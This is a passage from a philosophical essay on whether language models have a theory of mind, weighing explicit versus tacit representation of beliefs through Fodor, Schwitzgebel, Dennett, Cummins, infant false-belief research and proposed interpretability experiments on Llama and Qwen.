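The other interpretation is that the model does not represent the attitude at all. It retrieves an old value in every case, and only the wording of the question makes the answer about a belief. There would then be no more reason to say that the model tacitly represents belief than that it tacitly represents photography.

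Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes beliefs from other representations, such as photographs. If someone phones Alice to tell her that the food truck has moved, her belief about its location should change, but a photograph in her bag showing the old location should not. A model that updated both, or neither, would be treating beliefs like photographs. A model that updated only her belief might still be relying on a simple difference between people and objects.

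A better test would keep the agent and the content the same and vary the attitude. In one story, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before it moves. In another, she knows it is on Juniper Lane and tells its owner that Elm Avenue would be a perfect spot. Alice should go to Elm Avenue in the first story because she believes the truck is there, but in the second she hopes it will be there and might ask the owner to move it. Neither story uses the word "believes" or "hopes", so the model has to infer the attitude.

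Suppose the model predicts both actions correctly. The attitude would be explicit if researchers found a state that differed between the stories, and swapping it switched the predicted action both in these stories and in unrelated ones. The attitude would be tacit if they found no such state, but a single mechanism produced the characteristic effects of belief across many stories. If they found only separate shortcuts for different kinds of story, the attitude would be absent. A tacit attitude would be the hardest to establish, because a search can miss a state that exists.

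Whether a tacit attitude would count as a representation depends on the theory. *The Many Problems of Representation* allows that a network's weights can represent lasting patterns in the world if learning shaped them to match those patterns. Ramsey would say that the weights cause the right answers without representing those patterns.

A vehicle for each part would still not make the whole attribution explicit, because the parts also have to be joined. Steele and colleagues found separate signals for "belief, not reality" and "blue", but having both is like knowing that there is some fact involving cats while separately thinking "cat". The model may not have needed to join them because Anna was the only believer in the text, just as the Z-landers did not need to represent Z-land.

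### Whether the same standard excludes infants

A standard for theory of mind that requires an explicit attitude may exclude infants as well as models. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon showed infants an adult who saw a piece of melon go into one box and was away when it moved to another. The infants' looking times suggested that they expected her to reach into the first box. The infants might have attributed a belief to her, but Butterfill and Apperly point out that tracking registration would be enough to produce this expectation.

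Low, Apperly and colleagues propose in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that people have more than one system for understanding minds. Infants, children and adults share an efficient system that uses a minimal theory of mind. A flexible system that represents beliefs as such develops later. If they are right, the standard excludes infants, and adults when they rely on the efficient system alone. Butterfill and Apperly cite an experiment in which adults took longer to answer unexpected questions about someone's belief than matched questions about reality. This suggests that adults, like the models, sometimes work out a belief only when asked.

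However, the evidence that infants track false beliefs has weakened. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) noted that children could pass some of the tasks by tracking only whether a person knows something. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), Hernik, Kampis and colleagues tested 160 children aged about two, using the original materials and with two of the original researchers on the team. They concluded that the method does not reliably get children to predict actions, so it cannot show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. In another large replication, Kaltefleiter (2022) found that children looked to the correct place more often than chance in one false-belief condition but less often than chance in the other, although a child who consistently tracked the character's belief should have done well in both.

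The largest recent study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), tested the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. In it, 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults watched cartoons of a chase in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. The adults' eye movements distinguished the two cases as predicted, but the toddlers' did not. Zimmer, who worked on the study, reports that toddlers tended to look towards the real hiding place in both cases, more so when the chaser did not know. Zimmer suspects that the cartoons caused this, since they may have differed in timing or been too demanding. The result therefore does not show that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance.

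The objection that a strict standard would exclude infants is therefore weak, because it is not clear that infants track false beliefs at all. If later studies find that they do, but only by tracking registration, the standard should treat infants and models alike.

Slightly older children are a more useful comparison. Dienes and Perner describe experiments in which children of about three looked towards the place where a character wrongly thought an object was, but pointed to its real location when asked where the character would go. They suggest that the children's looks came from learned patterns, such as "people look for things where they last put them", rather than from an understanding of belief. They add that neural networks are good at completing such patterns.

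To separate the two, researchers used a story in which the patterns conflict. For example, Sally puts the marble in the box, asks Anne to move it to the basket and leaves, but Anne forgets. Sally now believes the marble is in the basket, although she last saw it in the box. Children looked towards the correct place less often in this kind of story than in the usual one, but their spoken answers hardly changed.

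The same story would be a good test of the divergence signal. In the stories that Sahin and colleagues used, the believed location was always where the object had once been, so the model could answer by retrieving that earlier location. Sally's marble was never in the basket, so to answer correctly, the model would have to get the location from what she asked Anne to do.

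## Whether theory of mind requires explicit representation of beliefs

A representationalist can argue in four steps that theory of mind requires explicit representation of beliefs:

1. To attribute a belief to Sally is to be in a state whose content is that she has that belief, and which has its effects because of that content.
2. Content has effects only through a vehicle that carries it.
3. Content that is only derivable, or only tacit, has no vehicle.
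4. So a system in which Sally's belief is only derivable or tacit does not attribute that belief to her.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. It applies to the system that attributes a belief to Sally, not to Sally herself. Someone could hold that Sally's belief is only a pattern in what she is disposed to do and still think that a system needs an inner vehicle to represent that pattern.

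### Fodor's reasons for requiring a vehicle

Premise 2, that content acts only through a vehicle, comes from Jerry Fodor. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", where "intentional" means being about something. In the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that for any organism *O* and any attitude *A* towards a proposition *P*, there is a relation *R* and a mental representation *M* such that

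*M* means that *P*, and *O* has *A* if and only if *O* bears *R* to *M*.

Less formally, to believe something is to have a symbol with that meaning in one's "belief box", and to hope for it is to have the same symbol in one's "hope box". The boxes stand for the different effects of beliefs and hopes. An observer who attributes the false belief to Sally therefore has a symbol meaning "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" in her own belief box.

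Fodor wanted to explain how one thought can cause another in a way that makes sense. For example, the thought that it is going to rain may lead someone to think that she will go indoors, which is a reasonable response. But meaning is not a physical force, so it is puzzling how a thought's meaning could affect what happens next. Fodor found his answer in computers. A symbol has both a meaning and a form, and its form determines its effects, much as a key's shape determines which locks it will open. A computer responds only to form, but a designer can build it so that its operations respect the symbols' meanings, for example by deriving only conclusions that follow from the premises. On this account, a thought's content can affect other thoughts only through the form of a symbol.

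A machine of this kind could start with "Sally wants the marble" and "Sally believes the marble is in the basket", and derive "Sally will look in the basket" by copying the name of the container from the second sentence into the new one. The same procedure would work for any container.

Fodor thought this was the only available theory of mental processes that was not known to be false. That was a better reason to accept it in 1987 than it is now, because neural networks have since learned to do many things that once seemed to need symbols and explicit rules. But premise 2 does not depend on Fodor's whole theory, because the distinct vehicle Steiner requires need not have a grammar. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) likewise argues that a network can have beliefs and desires without a language of thought. A direction in the residual stream can play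 the same role as Fodor's symbols if later layers respond to it in the right way.

### Dispositions instead of inner states

Dispositionalists reject premise 1 because they do not think an attribution has to be an inner state with a particular content. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version of this view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. In his example, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair, and so on. Any inner architecture can underlie the belief if it reliably supports this pattern of dispositions. By the same standard, a system attributes the false belief to Sally if it is disposed to predict that she will go to the basket and that she will be surprised, to tell her about the move if its goal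 is to help her, and so on.

Schwitzgebel argues that the dispositional notion of belief is the one people have a use for. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture, so we say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, since that is what matters when we choose their birthday presents. That word would be more useful than either "schmelieve" or a sense of "believe" that excludes Jordan, and Schwitzgebel suggests that it captures what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

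Dennett reaches a similar position with his intentional stance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* explains, someone taking this stance assumes that a system is rational, assigns it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts its behaviour from them. For Dennett, if the predictions succeed, the system has those attitudes, and there is nothing more to having them. He considers the patterns in behaviour real, but if two different sets of attitudes explain the behaviour equally well, he denies that there is any fact about which set is correct. On this view, it can be true that the chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, though Fodor answers that the program operates on that principle without ever having the thought.

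In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how minds are built. One difficulty he raises is specifying which representations play the causal role that makes something a belief. In Llama, for example, several states contribute to the answer about Carla's cup, although Prakash and colleagues could say what each one did. Another problem for representationalists is that none of these states means that Carla believes anything.

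Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that inner representations explain behaviour that dispositions only describe. Schwitzgebel describes a person who gets an email about a closed bridge, drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only on approaching it. He thinks there is no clear answer to whether the driver believed that the bridge was closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the driver had stored the belief but failed to access it, which explains both the mistake and the later recollection. They also think that experiments can establish which beliefs a person has stored. For example, someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127, because they have to infer it.

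This is a good argument for looking inside a mind, but it does not establish premise 1. A dispositionalist can accept that the driver had a stored representation and still use the word "belief" for the wider pattern. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to the ordinary notion of belief, and that disputes about which one is really belief are at least partly verbal.

Language models don't easily meet the dispositional standard either. In the household tasks of Juneja and colleagues, some models were much better at reporting what a partner knew than at acting on it, so they had only some of the relevant dispositions. Schwitzgebel calls such mixtures in-between cases. His account also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. To avoid settling whether AI systems are conscious, he suggests the term "belief*" for a state with only the other dispositions.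 Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for a similar reason in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. Even a dispositionalist has a practical reason to consider internal representations, since dispositions cover many untested situations and knowing the mechanism helps predict what a model would do in them.

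### What can act without a vehicle

Fodor himself allowed exceptions to the principle behind premise 2. Because of Carroll's regress, he accepted that some rules have to be built into a system. He held that a program can be explicit but need not be, while data structures, which correspond to the contents of thoughts, must be explicit. The chess program needs explicit representations of the board, because it computes with them, but it does not need a statement about bringing out its queen.

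Fodor also restricted his theory to core cases, much as chemists identify water with H₂O even though the water in the Charles River contains impurities. He claimed that an attitude needs a matching representation only when it is an episode in a mental process, such as a step in a chain of reasoning. A person who would accept an obscure theorem if shown the proof need not have a representation of it yet.

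With these concessions, Fodor's principle allows knowledge of how beliefs work to be tacit. It requires a vehicle for the attribution of a belief to Sally only if that attribution is a step towards the prediction. Reasoning with Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind has no step about belief, so the principle does not apply to it. Premise 1 implies that such reasoning attributes no belief to Sally.

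Steiner thinks the principle is too strict even for core cases. A network's weights determine how one pattern of activity leads to the next, and they can hold background knowledge that affects this without ever becoming active. He doubts that thinking could happen without any explicit representation, but he holds that some of the contents that shape it are not explicit. A network's answer of "basket" depends on the assumption that marbles do not move by themselves, but its activations may not represent this assumption.

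Fodor could call this a built-in rule. But the same weights hold both general rules and particular facts, so it is hard to separate program from data in a network. When a model correctly answers a question about what Ptolemy believed, its weights turn a vector for "Ptolemy" into a vector for his view of the sun. Chalmers suggests that a network has its dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. This fits Fodor's principle fairly well, because the attribution to Ptolemy affects the answer once it is in the activations. But the information had to be in the weights first, and if those weights also hold many other facts, the information had no distinct vehicle there in Steiner's sense. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for lasting knowledge.

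Sally's belief is a better case for premise 2, because it cannot be in the weights. It could still affect the answer without a vehicle if it were embodied in a temporary state, as in program C. But if Sally had put the marble in the box and Anne had moved it to the basket, C would be in a different state and answer "box" instead of "basket". Some physical difference in C causes the different answers, and one can fairly ask why that is not a vehicle.

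One test is whether an experimenter can change C's answer about Sally alone. If the experimenter can make C answer "box" for Sally while C still answers correctly about Anne's belief and the marble's real location, the changed part is distinct enough to be a vehicle, though its content would still have to be established. If every change that affects the answer about Sally also disturbs the other answers, C has only a general state that produces all of them. Premise 2 is plausible in this form, because content that nobody could change separately would seem to have no separate effects.

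### Attributions made when they are needed

Premise 3, that derivable content has no vehicle, is true only until the system derives that content. Once program B has written down what Sally believes, it has an explicit attribution that plays the role that premise 1 requires.

It is less clear whether B has a belief about Sally's belief before someone asks. Fodor makes two suggestions about dispositional beliefs, and they have different implications for B. The first is that to have such a belief is to be disposed to form the matching representation. B has that disposition, so it would have the belief. The second is that people's dispositional beliefs are whatever follows from their occurrent beliefs by principles of inference that they explicitly accept. B uses its principle without explicitly accepting it, so it would have no belief about Sally's belief until someone asks. Quilty-Dunn and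 Mandelbaum would also say it has none until then, since they count only stored representations as beliefs.

This matters little to Fodor, because he thinks only occurrent attitudes cause anything. Attributing a belief only when asked should also be enough for theory of mind. Adults seem to work out some of other people's beliefs this way, and nobody concludes that they cannot attribute beliefs.

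The trigger for the derivation matters more than its timing. B works out Sally's belief only when asked about it. If B controlled a helpful robot in the same room, the robot would not warn Sally as she reached for the basket, because nothing would have led B to consider what she believed. People often notice that someone is mistaken without being asked. To test whether a language model does the same, an experimenter could give it a task in which a character's false belief matters but no question mentions it, such as writing the next line of a story, and check whether the belief becomes readable from the model's activations.

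A vehicle that appears at the last moment must also have the right content. The state that produces Llama's answer is explicit, so premise 3 does not exclude it, but premise 1 does because the state seems to represent only the drink. Chalmers makes a similar point about concepts in general. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the system represents a complete proposition, it could believe that proposition, want it to be true or merely suppose it.

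Chalmers describes a method that might detect a complete attribution. In 2024 Feng and colleagues trained one probe to recognise names in a network's activations and another to recognise countries. A third probe detected which name the network had bound to which country, and together they produced propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This works because the vectors for bound items share values in one part of the activation space. An attribution of belief would need two bindings, one between the marble and the basket and another between the result and Sally:

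Believes(Sally, In(marble, basket)).

Suppose the story also had Anne believing that the marble was in the box. A successful probe would have to match each believer with the right place. To show that the model used these bindings, the experimenter would then swap them and check whether the model's predictions about Sally and Anne were swapped too.

### Executing a rule and believing it

Cummins argues that executing a rule is different from believing it. He imagines a program that finds faults in appliances. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and has to reason from this belief before deciding to check the plug. An expert follows a rule to check the plug if the appliance doesn't start. The expert doesn't need to reason, and so is faster and makes different kinds of mistakes. Cummins concludes that the novice and the expert know different things.

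A program can store an expert's rule in memory, where it can consult the rule, or have the rule among the instructions it executes. Cummins counts only the rule in memory as knowledge. Executing an instruction amounts to having a disposition, and in that sense a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch". Unlike executed rules, beliefs can be used as premises in reasoning and revised in response to evidence.

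B executes the principle that people go on believing a thing is where they last saw it, but by Cummins's standard it does not believe this principle, because it cannot use it as a premise or revise it in response to evidence. For example, B cannot use the principle to work out that Anne should hide Sally's birthday present while Sally is out, and it would not rely on the principle less after meeting several people who had heard about a move by phone. B still explicitly attributes a belief to Sally. Whether it has a theory of mind therefore depends on whether "theory" means knowledge of principles or only the ability to attribute beliefs and predict from them. The usual definition requires only this ability, which the false-belief task was designed to test.

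Language models seem to do better than B. A good one can state the principle when asked, use it to plan a surprise party, and set it aside for a story in which everyone is telepathic. But the principle a model states may be unconnected to the mechanism it uses to answer false-belief questions. It could have learned the statement separately, from psychology textbooks in its training text. Cummins notes that neither knowing a rule nor being able to execute it is sufficient for the other.

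An experimenter could test the connection by telling a model that all the characters are telepathic and then asking only where Sally will look. If the model answers "basket" but can still repeat that everyone is telepathic and explain what follows from that, the principle it states is separate from the one it executes. If it answers "box", the information about telepathy has affected the mechanism, and patching might show where. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the divergence signal that Sahin and colleagues found should then weaken.

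Even an answer of "box" would not show that the model's weights contain a belief about how people form beliefs. The vehicle for the revised principle is the prompt and the activations it produces. The weights don't change, so the model will go back to the old principle in its next conversation. A model that can revise the principle when prompted avoids Cummins's objection by representing the principle explicitly.

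### Which rule a mechanism embodies

It is also hard to say which rule a mechanism executes. A rubber band conforms to Cummins's rule "if pulled, then stretch", but equally to "if pulled, then store energy" and "if pulled, then become thinner". Nothing about the rubber band makes one of these the rule it executes. The same problem arises for a network that embodies something about Sally. Premise 1 makes the problem serious, since an attribution must have its effects because it has one content rather than another.

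More testing removes some of the uncertainty. The earlier worked example described each story by three yes-or-no facts, which makes eight kinds of story. A rule gives one of two answers for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The classic Sally story is of one kind, and a correct answer to it leaves 128 rules. In general, with *n* such facts, correct answers to *k* kinds of story leave

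2^(2ⁿ − *k*)

possible rules. Testing all eight kinds leaves only one.

But the same answers about where Sally will look can fit several accounts of what the network represents. The network might embody the rule that Sally believes the marble is where she last saw it, that she registers it there in Butterfill and Apperly's sense, or simply that she will go there. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions the parallel dispute about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only keep track of their behaviour. He points out that researchers in such disputes can agree on what the infants respond to and how they behave, and still disagree about what the infants represent. There is no accepted theory of content that would settle the matter.

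Explicit representations raise the same problem, but they allow more ways to investigate it. Chalmers divides most theories of content into those based on information (what a state correlates with) and those based on use (what the state causes). Many now combine the two. If a network has a separate state for Sally's belief, an experimenter can find which stories produce it, then copy it into the network as it processes other stories and see what it causes. The experimenter can't do this with a rule embodied in the whole mechanism, because there is no separate state to copy. A state that caused the model to predict Sally's surprise as well as her search in the basket would be more likely to represent a belief than one that affected only the predicted search.

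Davies's requirement of a common cause shows which answers depend on the same mechanism, but it can still leave the content too general. The divergence signal in Qwen2.5-14B, for example, could be about copies of any kind. Dennett would accept that there is no fact of the matter about what the signal represents. That answer is a bigger problem for a representationalist, because a state that could equally be about beliefs or copied lists does not meet premise 1.

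### A lookup table, the three programs and the transformers

A lookup table that pairs the complete text of each story and question with an answer is the simplest system that could answer false-belief questions. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a more ambitious version to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ possible 50-word stories, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No real device could therefore hold a complete table, but a model could memorise the published stories.

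The table's entries are explicit, because the device reads them. The entry for the Sally story is the word "basket", which is not an attribution of belief. Suppose its maker changed the entry to "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" and built the device to print only the last word. The entry would now have the right content for human readers. But the device would give the same answer if the entry were "Fred hopes the marble is in the basket", so the words about Sally and believing don't affect its output. An explicit sentence is not enough for attribution unless its content affects what the system does.

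Yetman argues that language models rely on representations at least some of the time, not just on memorisation and table lookup. In an example he takes from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and where things are, one explanation covers all its successes, whereas an account of its nerves and muscles would differ each time. Similarly, a single state that meant "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" could explain why a system predicts her search, her surprise and what she will tell Anne. A lookup table has a separate, unconnected entry for each of these predictions.

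Dispositionalists who consider only behaviour would have to accept that a complete lookup table attributes beliefs to other agents. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that on such views even a solid piece of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved like a believer, though presumably no piece of wood could behave that way.

The table below shows the results under four standards, assuming that programs A, B and C have been extended to the same wide range of stories and questions, and that the lookup table covers only published stories. The entries for Llama and Qwen are for answers given without written reasoning.

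| System | Behaves as if it attributes the belief | Explicit attribution when it answers | Explicit attribution before the question | Principle available as a premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Program C | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lookup table | Only in listed stories | No, only the answer | No | No |
| Llama-3-70B | In simple stories | Not found, only the drink | Not found, only its parts | Not tested |
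| Qwen2.5-14B | In simple stories | Not found, only "use the stored value" | Not tested | Not tested |
| A model that first writes "Sally thinks it is in the basket" | In most stories | Yes, if the answer depends on the sentence | No | Only if it also writes the principle |

The four-step argument requires only that the system have an explicit attribution when it answers. A and B meet this requirement, but C does not. Requiring the system to have an attribution before it is asked the question would exclude B. Requiring the principle as a premise would exclude even A, which has a written record of everyone's beliefs. Both standards seem too strict for theory of mind as psychologists define it.

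The experiments on Llama and Qwen don't rule out what they failed to find, because their stories gave the models little need to keep several people's conflicting beliefs apart.

The Llama entry also depends on what counts as a single vehicle. Steiner allows a vehicle to be in several pieces, with different parts of the system representing different aspects of one event. When Llama answers, the words "Carla" and "believes" in the question have their own activations, and the last position carries "coffee". Together these might form a vehicle for the attribution that Carla believes the cup contains coffee. But the pieces would have to work as a unit, and so far there is evidence only that the model uses some of them to find the drink.

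A story with two mistaken characters could test this. In the story, Carla believes a cup contains coffee, Bob believes it contains tea, and it really contains beer. The experimenter would prompt the model for both beliefs, then exchange the activations that link each character to a drink, and ask who will be surprised to find tea in the cup. Without the exchange, the right answer is Carla. If the exchange changed the answer to Bob without changing the model's answer about what the cup really contains, the separate pieces would be working as two attributions of belief.
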